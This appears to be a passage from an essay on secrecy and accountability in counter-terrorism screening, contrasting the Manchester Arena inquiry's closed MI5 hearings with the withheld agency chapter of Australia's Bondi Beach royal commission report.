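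A centre can do part of this work without revealing anything. It can send each complaint to a reviewer who had no part in the original decision, give every complainant the same reply, and correct any mistakes without announcing them. A wronged person gets no apology, but the correction should keep them from missing more flights.

The correction also has to reach everyone who received the false alert. If the centre shared the alert with five partners and each has an independent 90% chance of correcting its own copy, there is only a 59% chance that all five will do so. The record should list the recipients, and the centre should ask each one to confirm that it has corrected its copy.

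### The closed volume on Manchester

Public inquiries into attacks face the same conflict between secrecy and scrutiny. The Manchester Arena inquiry heard most of its evidence from MI5 and counter-terrorism police in private in November 2021. The closed hearings lasted ten days and included five MI5 witnesses, according to ITV's *What have we learnt from the three Manchester Arena Inquiry reports?* (2023). The chairman, Saunders, then wrote a closed volume for MI5, the police, the home secretary and others with clearance to read it. He planned a separate closed document for his recommendations, after hearing from both organisations on what was practical.

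Saunders explained why he had not relied only on the agencies' internal reviews, although David Anderson had observed and verified them. Corporate representatives had presented the reviews and their conclusions, and Anderson had not seen or heard everything that the inquiry did. Direct evidence from the officers produced several important facts that Saunders could publish.

Saunders, the chairman, put the burden on MI5 to persuade him that disclosure would damage national security. He gave weight to its expertise, as the Supreme Court requires, but refused to "rubber-stamp" its claims, warning that people might otherwise think MI5 was using secrecy to cover up mistakes. He was well placed to challenge MI5 because he had run the High Court's terrorism list and served as a judicial commissioner.

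The bereaved families could not attend the closed hearings, so they could not challenge the witnesses' answers. Their lawyers suggested topics beforehand, and the inquiry's own counsel questioned the witnesses. Saunders published a summary of as much of the evidence as he thought safe, but acknowledged that his open report would raise questions he could not answer in public.

This accountability is only partial. The public knows that MI5 missed a potentially important step because an officer delayed, but not what the intelligence was or what the step would have been, so outsiders cannot check the finding. People who design centres also cannot learn much from it about the software, such as which triggers flagged Abedi or how many other people the same triggers flagged.

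### Bondi: a chapter withheld

Australia's inquiry into the Bondi Beach attack had published less about the country's agencies by late 2026. On 14 December 2025 two gunmen fired on about 1,000 people celebrating Chanukah, killing 15 and wounding 40. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said soon afterwards that ASIO had examined one of the alleged attackers in 2019 and found no sign of a continuing threat. The case resembles the British ones involving closed subjects of interest, and raises the question of whether anything should have brought him back to ASIO's attention.

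The public version of the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Interim Report* (2026) does not disclose whether software flagged either suspect, or what anyone did about it. Virginia Bell, a former High Court judge, delivered the report on 30 April. Parts of every chapter and five of the 14 recommendations appear only in a confidential version. The legal magazine LSJ reported that Bell withheld an entire chapter on what the agencies did before the attack, because the surviving suspect faces trial on 59 charges.

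Material withheld to protect a fair trial needs different treatment from material withheld to protect an intelligence method. The need for a fair trial is temporary, and Open Forum's *More questions than answers* quotes the report as saying that a public version of the chapter should follow once the criminal proceedings are over. The harm from revealing an intelligence method may last for decades. If an inquiry labels each passage with the reason for withholding it, the passages withheld for a trial will be much easier to release later.

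The public part of the report found that existing laws had not hindered the agencies in preventing or responding to the attack. Ministers have quoted this finding, but it concerns the agencies' powers, not how well they used them. The report also found that the share of intelligence funding devoted to counter-terrorism fell significantly between 2020 and 2025, although total budgets grew. This is relevant to the minister's responsibility as well as the analysts'. The government tried to keep documents about ASIO's counter-terrorism funding secret, but the commission refused to allow it, according to J-Wire's *Antisemitism inquiry gets full counter-terrorism data* (2026).

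Bell recommended a review of the Joint Counter-Terrorism Teams, in which federal and state police work with ASIO. The review would cover the teams' leadership, access to systems and information sharing. The Australian Government (2026) accepted the recommendation and proposed an independent review that would report within three months of starting. The findings would go to the agencies that run the teams, so the public may learn little from them.

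The government answered the five secret recommendations in a classified response. It may carry out all of them, but voters and journalists cannot check whether it does, so someone with clearance and no part in the work needs to check for them.

Bell's commission heard 348 witnesses over 62 days and finished its public hearings on 26 August. According to SBS News' *Antisemitism royal commission to report later than planned* (2026), she asked for four more days to deliver the final report so that it would not overshadow the first anniversary of the attack. The report is due on 18 December 2026 and had not appeared by 5 December. The chapter on the agencies may be delayed further because of the trial.
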